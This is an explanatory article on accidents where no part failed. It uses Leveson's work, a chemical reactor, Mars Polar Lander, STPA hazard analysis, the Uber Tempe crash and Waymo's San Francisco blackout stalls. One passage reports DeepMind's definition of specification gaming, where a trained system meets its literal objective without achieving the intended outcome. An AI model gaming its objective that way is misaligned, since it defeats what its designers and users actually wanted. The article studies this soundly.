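# Harm from AI systems that are functioning exactly as built

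## How a system can cause harm without failing

Some AI systems cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. The code runs as written, the sensors and servers work, and the model produces the kind of output its training led to, yet people end up injured, misled or worse off. The flaw lies in what the designers asked for, what they assumed about the world, or how working parts interact. Safety engineers studied this kind of harm in chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft long before machine learning was widely used, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

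Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the program should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. The computer had added catalyst to the reactor and had just started to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. The cooling flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

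According to Leveson, no component had failed, and the program met its requirements. Leaving the controls unchanged after a fault is reasonable when a plant is running steadily, but dangerous when a reaction has begun and the cooling has not yet increased to match it.

### Reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. A component fails when it does not perform the function set out in those requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned events that cause unacceptable losses. It therefore depends on what happens to people, property and the environment rather than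 on whether each part meets its requirements.

A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it consistently makes its product while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. Leveson explains such cases by separating a system's mission from the constraints on how it pursues that mission. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison its neighbours. Measuring how well the plant fulfils its mission does not show whether it meets that constraint.

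Systems can also be safe with unreliable parts. Fail-safe equipment, for example, settles into a harmless state when it breaks. Operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable in the engineering sense, but they have often prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, the operators followed the instructions from their training, which led them into the accident.

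Sometimes making a system more reliable makes it less safe, or the reverse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure. The best protections against accidentally detonating a nuclear bomb also make the bomb less likely to go off when its owners want it to.

Reliability and safety also call for different evidence. An engineer can assess a valve's reliability from the valve and its specification. The valve's safety has meaning only in relation to a particular plant and the valve's job there, which is why Leveson calls safety an emergent property, one that arises from the interaction of the parts. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, she gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but far more dangerous to fire in the mall. The same is true of software.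 The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

### Component-failure and component-interaction accidents

Leveson's 2004 model divides accidents into two types. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts stop meeting their requirements and this causes the loss, perhaps through a cascade of further failures. In a component-interaction accident, the loss comes from how working parts affect each other. In 2004 she called the second type a "system accident", a term she took from Charles Perrow, who held that some such accidents are inevitable.

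The usual remedies for broken parts do little about bad interactions. Engineers commonly treat component failures as random events and guard against them with stronger parts or spares, since two independent parts will seldom break at once. But design errors are not random, so a second computer at the English reactor, running the same program, would have held the cooling water low just as the first one did. Spare parts can even cause new problems. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to protect against software errors. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

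She goes further and doubts that software can fail at all. A program is a design without a physical body, so it cannot wear out or crack. Many fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a loss back to the events that could produce it, include boxes labelled "Software Fails", and she dismisses these as useless. Her usage is stricter than the ordinary one. A coding error that makes a program depart from its written requirements is a failure by her own later definition, and it is simplest to count it as one.

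Some accidents are hard to classify as either a system failing or a system working as built. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its software kept the engine thrust reversers locked until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, to prevent the reversers from opening in flight. The ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, needed either the same compression or wheels turning at more than 72 knots on both sides. According to the official investigation (transcript published by the University of Bielefeld, 1996), the crew had added about 20 knots because of reported wind shear and banked the aircraft against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew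 could not override them. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

John Thomas (2018), a colleague of Leveson's at MIT, presents the crash as a non-failure accident because the investigators found the aircraft serviceable. Officially, the main cause was the crew's decisions, above all to continue landing with an excessive tailwind when they could still have gone around. The design of the braking logic was a further influence. Both accounts fit the recorded facts, but they differ on whether the crew count as parts of the system and how much anyone can expect of them.

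### As coded, as specified and as intended

The phrase "as built" can mean that a system does what its code or training makes it do, what its specification requires, or what its designers intended. For the English reactor, the code matched the specification, but neither captured what the designers intended. In the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, the code, the specification and the intention all differed.

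Mars Polar Lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs, and its software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the craft would not tip over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement made the sensors give a brief false signal. Engineers knew about these signals, according to JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000), the review by the laboratory that managed the mission. But the software recorded a touchdown if a signal lasted for two consecutive readings, and it kept that record. When the software began to act on the sensor data at 40 metres, the recorded touchdown would have made it shut the engines down at once. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. It sent no data during the descent, so this remains the most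 probable cause of the loss rather than a proven one, though the review board had little doubt about it.

The software did what its code made it do, which was plainly not what the engineers intended, but whether it met its specification is harder to settle. Leveson holds that it did, because the software engineers had been told that such signals meant a landing. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which examined the loss for NASA, found no requirement to clear false signals before using the sensor data. JPL's review board found a requirement to ignore premature signals, but one that did not describe those from leg deployment. The board also wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". The answer depends on how much a general requirement covers when it omits the case that matters.

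Systems that learn from data make this difficulty much larger, because nobody writes out their behaviour as instructions. Developers choose training data and an objective function, a formula that scores the model's output, and training adjusts the model until the score is good. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's CSET, distinguishes the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system predicts or optimises in place of what people want. For instance, predicting the next word of a text is a proxy for responding sensibly to any prompt.

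In 2018, DeepMind researchers distinguished in much the same way between an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour), as Analytics India Magazine reported. In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Rob Alexander (2018) pointed out that gaps between such specifications are not unique to machine learning or even to software, and that machine learning only adds new ways to produce them.

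Machine learning mostly adds the problem of missing specifications. The requirement for the reactor's computer was wrong, but it covered the case, and anyone could read it and work out what the program would do when an alarm came at a bad moment. An objective function scores a model on the examples its developers have collected and doesn't specify how it should behave on everything else. An image classifier, for example, learns from a finite set of labelled pictures, though its designers want it to classify any picture correctly. No document lists the right response to every prompt a chatbot might receive, so much of its output can't be checked against a detailed requirement. Under Leveson's definitions, there can be no failure where there are no requirements, stated or assumed, so a trained model could do a great deal of damage without ever failing.

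A system can work as trained and specified and still fail to do what its designers meant. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at DeepMind, call this "specification gaming", which they define as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers and learns nothing.

### The replacement test

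A system was functioning as built if the harm would still have occurred had every part fully met its own specification. If a pipe cracks and gas escapes, the accident counts as a failure, because a sound pipe would have prevented the leak. This test extends Leveson's remark that more reliable components would not have prevented the reactor accident. It is a working tool for sorting the cases that follow, not an established definition in safety engineering.

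For a trained model, the faultless copy is another model trained with the same data, objective and procedure. Two training runs seldom give identical models, so the test is whether both models tend to cause the harm, not whether both produce a particular output. A habit that the training rewarded would recur in the copy, but a corrupted file or a bug in the serving software would not.

Some cases only partly pass the test. In the reactor case, a gearbox with plenty of oil might not have set off the alarm that day, but the danger lay in the rule for handling alarms, and any other alarm at that moment would have had the same effect. At Warsaw, a brand-new A320 would have kept its spoilers and reversers locked for the same nine seconds, but a crew that kept to the tailwind limit would have aborted the landing. The Mars lander passes if its software only had to meet the requirements as written,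 but not if "faultless" includes a general requirement to ignore premature signals.

### Whether a bad requirement is itself a failure

A critic who considers this distinction wordplay can reasonably call the reactor accident a failure, because somebody wrote a bad requirement for the reactor's computer and the requirement did not do its job. Leveson herself attributes these accidents to errors in the design of the system, and saying that the design failed is compatible with everything that follows.

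When engineers test a part against a faulty specification and the part conforms to it, the test will not reveal the error. As Leveson points out in Communications of the ACM, software testing can establish that a program is consistent with its requirements, but not that the requirements are sound. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of test runs, has the same limit because it shows only that two formal models agree.

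She adds that in 40 years and hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen none in which programmers wrongly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because requirements for a complex system are hardly ever complete, so almost any bug can be blamed on a gap in them. The classification also depends heavily on who makes it. In the case of the Mars lander, for example, JPL's board faulted the implementation. Her narrower point about testing does not depend on her claim about these accidents.

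A test of the whole Mars Polar Lander, with legs, sensors and software working together, could have exposed the false signals from its touchdown sensors. Engineers ran such a test, but a design error had left the sensors wrongly wired, so the signals did not appear. According to the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, nobody repeated the test with the wiring corrected. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) records that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software was immune to such signals.

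Engineers can also look beyond the specification by analyzing a system on paper. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) argues that fault trees and similar techniques easily overlook unsafe requirements, and develops STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts. The lander only partly supports this criticism of fault trees, because the one drawn up for its descent did include a premature touchdown signal. A team of more than 50 senior experts prepared it before the landing. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, then described the design and testing of the software, and according to JPL, the description left the team with no concerns.

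## How STPA looks for unsafe behaviour, step by step

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could do harm, ideally before it does. In STPA, the analyst looks for commands that could put the system into a dangerous state, and then for reasons why a person or a machine might give them. The reason may be a broken part, or a rule that made sense to the people who wrote it. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model in which losses happen because the controls on a system do not keep its behaviour within safe limits. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, presents this model as extending, not replacing, the older view that safety means preventing failures.

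The English batch reactor is small enough to take through the whole method.

### The reactor accident in more detail

*Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (Trevor Kletz, 1981), in a safety newsletter at the British chemical company ICI, described the accident, which happened at another firm's plant. The reaction gave off heat, which a reflux condenser removed. Vapour rose from the reactor, cooling water condensed it, and the liquid ran back. Once the catalyst was added, the condenser needed more water.

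When the low-oil alarm sounded, the operators looked for the cause. They found that the oil level was normal, but by then the reactor had overheated.

Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, retell the accident and state that no components failed. Kletz's version makes this hard to accept in full, because a false signal suggests that a sensor, or something connected to it, was not working properly. But the signal was only the trigger, because the alarm rule would have held the cooling water flow at its current rate after a real fault too.

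### Defining losses and hazards

The first step is to list the losses that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. In *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, Thomas applies the method to this reactor and names two losses. People could die from exposure to a toxic chemical, or the company could lose money. He then names two hazards that could lead to these losses: the plant could release a toxic chemical or become unable to make its product.

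A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Listing hazards separately from losses keeps the analysis focused on what engineers can influence. For example, the designers of a chemical plant can't control whether the wind blows towards a town, but they have some control over whether the plant releases toxic chemicals.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook, advise against naming individual parts when listing hazards. A stuck water valve is one cause of a release, and an analyst who lists it as the hazard may overlook the others. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list is meant to define what unsafe means for this system.

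STPA restates each hazard as a constraint on the whole system. For example, the plant must not release toxic chemicals. A further constraint covers what must happen if it does, such as detecting the release and keeping people away.

The reactor's relief valve shows why the choice of hazards matters. It opened when the pressure rose, as it should, and may well have kept the vessel from bursting, but it released the contents into the atmosphere. If a burst vessel had been the only hazard listed, this outcome would have been classed as a success despite the release.

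### Drawing the control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In Thomas's version for the reactor, the operator is at the top and can start or stop the process. The computer comes next and can open or close the catalyst valve and the water valve. The valves and the plant are at the bottom. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up, including the status signals that report faults to the computer.

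Every controller in the diagram has a control algorithm, which is the rules it uses to choose commands, and a process model, which is its internal representation of the thing it controls. The process model may be a few variables in a program, and in a person it is usually called a mental model. In both cases, feedback should keep the process model up to date.

The arrows show only which messages can pass. An arrow from the operator to the computer means that the operator has a way to stop the process, but the operator may not use it in time, and the computer may not carry out the command.

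*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four conditions for controlling a process, taken from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. The reactor's computer could act, because it operated the water valve. But its alarm rule was unrelated to keeping the reactor cool and did not depend on how far the batch had progressed.

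Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. If the computer's job includes matching the cooling to the reaction, it needs feedback on whether there is catalyst in the reactor and how much water is flowing. That requires a flow meter and probably a temperature sensor, not just a record of which valves it has opened. Kletz doesn't say which of these the plant had.

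### Finding unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst goes through the commands one by one and asks when each could lead to a hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, this can happen in four ways:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
- The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
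- The controller stops a continuing command too soon or applies it for too long.

Each entry must also include the context. Opening the catalyst valve is a normal part of running the plant and is dangerous only in some contexts, such as when there is no cooling. If a command were dangerous in every context, the designers would have left it out.

The table below gives the entries from Thomas's tutorial for two of the computer's commands. X is a number of seconds that chemists and engineers would have to work out from the reaction, because STPA does not supply it.

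| Type of unsafe control action | Add catalyst (open the catalyst valve) | Open the water valve |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No entry | The computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open |
| Given | The computer opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open | No entry |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer opens the catalyst valve more than X seconds before the water valve | The computer opens the water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve |
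| Stopped too soon or applied too long | No entry | The computer stops opening the water valve too soon when the catalyst valve is open |

Which cells are empty depends on the hazard the analyst is considering. Withholding the catalyst releases nothing toxic, but it stops the plant from making its product, so it would belong in a table where lost production is the hazard. Adding catalyst for too long might also need an entry if too much could make the reaction run out of control.

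The accident best matches the last entry for the water valve, because the computer had begun to increase the cooling and then stopped. The match is loose, partly because Thomas's commands only open and close the valve, while the real valve was already open but letting through too little water. The catalyst valve may also have closed again before the alarm, while the reaction continued. A more accurate entry would be "the computer stops increasing the cooling water before the flow is high enough, while the catalyst is reacting". Leveson and Thomas allow for this by telling analysts to check any command that includes an amount for too much, too little and the wrong direction.

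They call the four types "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe command falls under one of them. The table can still be incomplete, because an analyst has to think of the contexts. An analyst who considered the reactor only in steady operation would fill in every cell and still miss the accident.

Entries stay in the table even if the plant has a safeguard against them. For example, the frozen cooling water stays in because the operators might not notice the reactor heating up. When this happened, they were busy checking the gearbox.

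### Writing loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. These explanations, called loss scenarios, tend to involve a few recurring causes, which the frozen cooling water example can illustrate.

The reactor had a **flawed control algorithm**. The programmers correctly implemented a rule that was wrong for part of the batch. Kletz objected to such blanket instructions, for computers or people, because a fault during start-up may need a different response from one during normal running or later in a batch.

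**A wrong process model.** Suppose the programmers had written a better rule that froze the controls only when the plant was running steadily. The program would then need a variable for the stage of the batch. If that variable still indicated steady running after the catalyst went in, the computer would hold the water low just as before, even though the rule was sound. People make the same kind of mistake. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing, and the thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

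A process model often goes wrong because feedback is missing or late. For example, the reactor's computer might record that it had ordered more water without measuring whether the flow had increased. Leveson and Stephanopoulos give two real cases. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed whether a valve had received power, not whether it had closed. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, operators did not know that a tower was dangerously full because it had no sensors above its maximum permitted liquid level.

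**Conflicting controllers.** Two controllers can issue incompatible commands to the same equipment, or each can leave a job to the other. An operator at the reactor might have opened the water valve by hand, and the computer could then have returned it to the frozen setting. Kletz reports a real case of the second problem, in which a computer at another plant printed a long list of alarms after a power failure. The designers had assumed that the operator would immediately shut the plant down, but he watched the list print and wondered what to do.

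Scenarios also include safe commands that have no effect, so STPA covers ordinary broken parts too. For example, the computer might send a command for more water, but the signal could get lost or the valve could jam.

### Turning a scenario into a design constraint

An analyst can turn an unsafe control action into a constraint by reversing it. For the delayed opening of the water valve, Thomas writes the constraint that the computer must open the water valve within X seconds of opening the catalyst valve. Leveson (2004), in the lecture notes *Software System Safety*, starts from a constraint on the whole system, that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst is added to the reactor. She derives from it the constraint that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

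Neither rule would clearly have prevented the accident. Water was already flowing when the alarm came, so the computer could have obeyed both and still held the flow too low. The scenario with the flawed algorithm leads to a more useful constraint:

*If an alarm occurs while the catalyst is reacting, the computer must continue to increase the cooling water until the flow is high enough for the reaction.*

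This leaves the designers free to write a separate alarm response for each stage of the batch, exempt the water valve from the freeze, add an independent cooling control, or choose another solution. It also gives the testers something specific to try, such as sending a false low-oil signal at each stage and measuring the water flow.

The new constraint needs its own analysis, because more water might be the wrong response if the alarm concerned a leak in the condenser. Kletz advised considering every fault separately in every operating mode, laborious work that the blanket rule had let everyone skip.

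Such a constraint is much easier to write after the accident than before it. Thomas's tutorial has the same limitation because its students analyse a reactor whose accident is already known. The exercise explains how STPA works, but comparisons on other systems are better evidence of what it can find.

### How FMEA treats the same reactor

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works up from the components, listing the ways each can fail and the causes and effects of each failure. A variant called FMECA also ranks the failures by severity and probability. Thomas traces the approach to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. In his sample worksheet for a water tank and valve, dirt or corrosion can make the valve stick closed, leaving no water. He rates this effect as catastrophic but of low probability, so the failure gets a very high criticality. A valve that sticks open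 ranks low because it only causes a false trip.

For the batch reactor, an FMEA would list a jammed water valve, a leaking catalyst valve, a computer without power and many other failures that a designer ought to know about. FMEA suits hardware faults such as one that Kletz's newsletter also describes, in which a microprocessor at an ICI plant was supposed to switch off its output signals if a power failure lasted more than 20 seconds, but instead opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps.

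An FMEA could also list the false oil signal that set off the reactor accident. The analyst could accurately describe its effect as "the computer sounds an alarm and leaves the controls as they are", which sounds harmless. The analyst would see the danger only by tracing that effect through the period just after the catalyst is added. A careful analyst might do this, but the FMEA worksheet has no column for it.

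The alarm rule would not be on the list, because a computer that follows its instructions has not failed. Thomas criticises FMEA in general for covering many failures that endanger nobody and omitting dangerous behaviour that does not start with a failure.

The plant's own safety study had a similar gap. According to Kletz, a team had done something like a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers ask what would happen if, for example, flow fell or pressure rose. But the computer's inner workings were a "black box" to the team. Kletz recommended asking exactly what the computer would do in response to every deviation, and what the consequences would be. If the team had asked this about each stage of the batch, it would probably have found the problem without STPA.

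### How a fault tree treats the same reactor

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction from FMEA. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, to find out which failures could together cause an accidental launch.

Thomas reproduces an early example in which a hot water tank ruptures. The tank ruptures only if the relief valve fails to lift (A) and at least one of three other things goes wrong: the temperature device does not actuate the controller (B), the controller does not actuate the gas valve (C), or the gas valve does not close (D). The fault tree joins B, C and D with an OR, and the result to A with an AND. The smallest combinations that rupture the tank, called minimal cut sets, are therefore A with B, A with C, and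 A with D. Since A appears in all of them, the relief valve deserves special attention.

If the failures are independent, the probability of a rupture is

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(D))].

If each failure has a probability of one in a thousand, this comes to about three in a million. That figure is far too low if a common cause such as corrosion or poor maintenance can disable several of the parts at once.

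A fault tree analysis of the batch reactor depends first on the event at the top of the tree, which the analyst has to choose by some other means. Leveson's lecture notes include a sample tree in which an explosion requires the pressure to be too high and two relief valves to stay shut. The real accident would not appear in such a tree, because the relief valve opened, but it would appear in a tree for the escape of the reactor's contents.

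Below that event, the analyst would need a branch for inadequate cooling. NPTEL, an Indian provider of engineering courses, includes one in a fault tree for excess pressure in a batch reactor. Under it, an analyst would probably list a jammed valve, a loss of water supply and a computer that commands too little water. The accident fits the last of these, so a fault tree can contain it. Leveson's sample tree has similar entries for a computer that gives a command too late or not at all, and she recommends fault trees in her notes for identifying potentially hazardous software behaviour.

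The tree may still not explain why the computer does not order enough water. Thomas points out that the technique has no rule for when to stop breaking events down, and that people often stop where the causes are no longer obvious. They could easily stop at this event, and nothing in the method prompts them to ask when a working computer running a correct program would not order enough water.

The same box also causes a problem for the calculation. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but the alarm rule holds the water flow where it is every time an alarm comes at the wrong moment. An analyst could estimate how often that would happen, but Thomas argues of flawed requirements in general that once somebody knows about the flaw, fixing it is far more effective than guessing its probability.

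## Self-driving cars: a death in Tempe and a blackout in San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) named her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that the car had no mechanical defect that could have affected its performance and that the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

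### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing a lit road with a 45 mph speed limit, about 115 metres from the nearest marked crossing. The car detected her with radar and lidar, which measures distance using laser light. The table is based on data the driving system recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
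| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around the object |
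| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 107 metres away. The NTSB calculated that full braking at any point in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. But the software didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

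The car's software predicted an object's path from its recent movements and a "goal", which was what objects of that class usually do. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions and started again. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software predicted that she would either stay still or move along the adjacent lane.

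Uber had also not designed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a marked crossing. The software could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB is not entirely clear about why. In one passage it blames the missing allowance for people who cross away from marked crossings, and in another it describes object recognition as hard for any self-driving system.

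Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones during tests.

### Why the car did not brake

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

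After the one-second delay, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. At the software's braking limit of 0.71 g, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed. The software's own braking limit was largely what made the collision unavoidable, which is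 why the software barely braked.

Volvo's built-in emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In STPA, analysts look for such conflicts between controllers. Uber avoided this conflict by turning off Volvo's system, but its own system could not do everything Volvo's could.

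In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on a rule for prioritising braking commands, and left Volvo's system on. It also removed the one-second delay and changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

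One unsafe control action in this case is of the "not given" type:

*The driving system does not command hard braking when a person is in the car's path and the operator has not taken over.*

The car failed to brake for two successive reasons. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software's process model wrongly showed nothing about to enter the car's path. After that, the model was close enough, since it showed a bicycle in the lane, which is also a reason to brake. But the control algorithm prevented braking, so better recognition in that last second would not have helped.

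### How far Tempe passes the replacement test

The driving software largely functioned as built. A faultless copy would have had the same delay and braking limit, and would also have discarded past positions. The failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian is a less certain case, because a model retrained on the same data might have recognised her as one.

The operator's job was to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, but phone records show that she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and probably would have avoided the crash or made it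 less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

If the operator counts as part of the system, the crash fails the test, because an operator who did her job would probably have prevented it. The crew at Warsaw raises the same difficulty.

Uber can still be criticised for relying on her. As with a trained model, it is fair to ask whether another operator whom Uber hired, trained and supervised the same way would tend to cause the same harm. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the recordings from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second operator in each car. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare.

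This evidence shows that distraction was foreseeable, but not that a typical operator would have been looking down at that moment. This operator failed at her job, and the system's other protections, working as designed, were not going to stop the car.

### How a cautious rule stopped cars in San Francisco

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 fits the test better. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, was running its driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go.

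Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote staff rose well above their usual number. Cars are meant to wait until staff have dealt with their requests, so some stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

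Such a system can go wrong abruptly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. At 55 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 66 a minute, only a fifth more, the queue grows by six cars every minute, so after half an hour 180 cars are waiting and a new request takes three minutes to answer. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then a large part of the fleet is stopped in the road.

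Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car then continued driving itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic human drivers.

Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand. The city counted at least four, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up crews arriving at the substation fire. Stationary Waymos also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents.

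The company's hotline for emergency services became a second bottleneck. City dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. The SFMTA cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The replacement test supports his view that it was not a software failure. New cars with the same software would have sent the same requests, and the same number of equally diligent staff would also have fallen behind. The substation did fail, and the disruption would not have happened that day without the fire. But the fire was only a trigger, like the low-oil signal at the English reactor, and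 any other blackout of that size could have had the same effect.

An unsafe control action here is of the "too late" type:

*Remote staff confirm that a car may cross only after it has stood for minutes at a dark junction, blocking traffic.*

Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable rule for a single car, but it became dangerous when hundreds of cars that shared one group of staff met the same problem on the same evening. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each one separately.

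### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo made two changes by the end of January 2026. An internal alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can react sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

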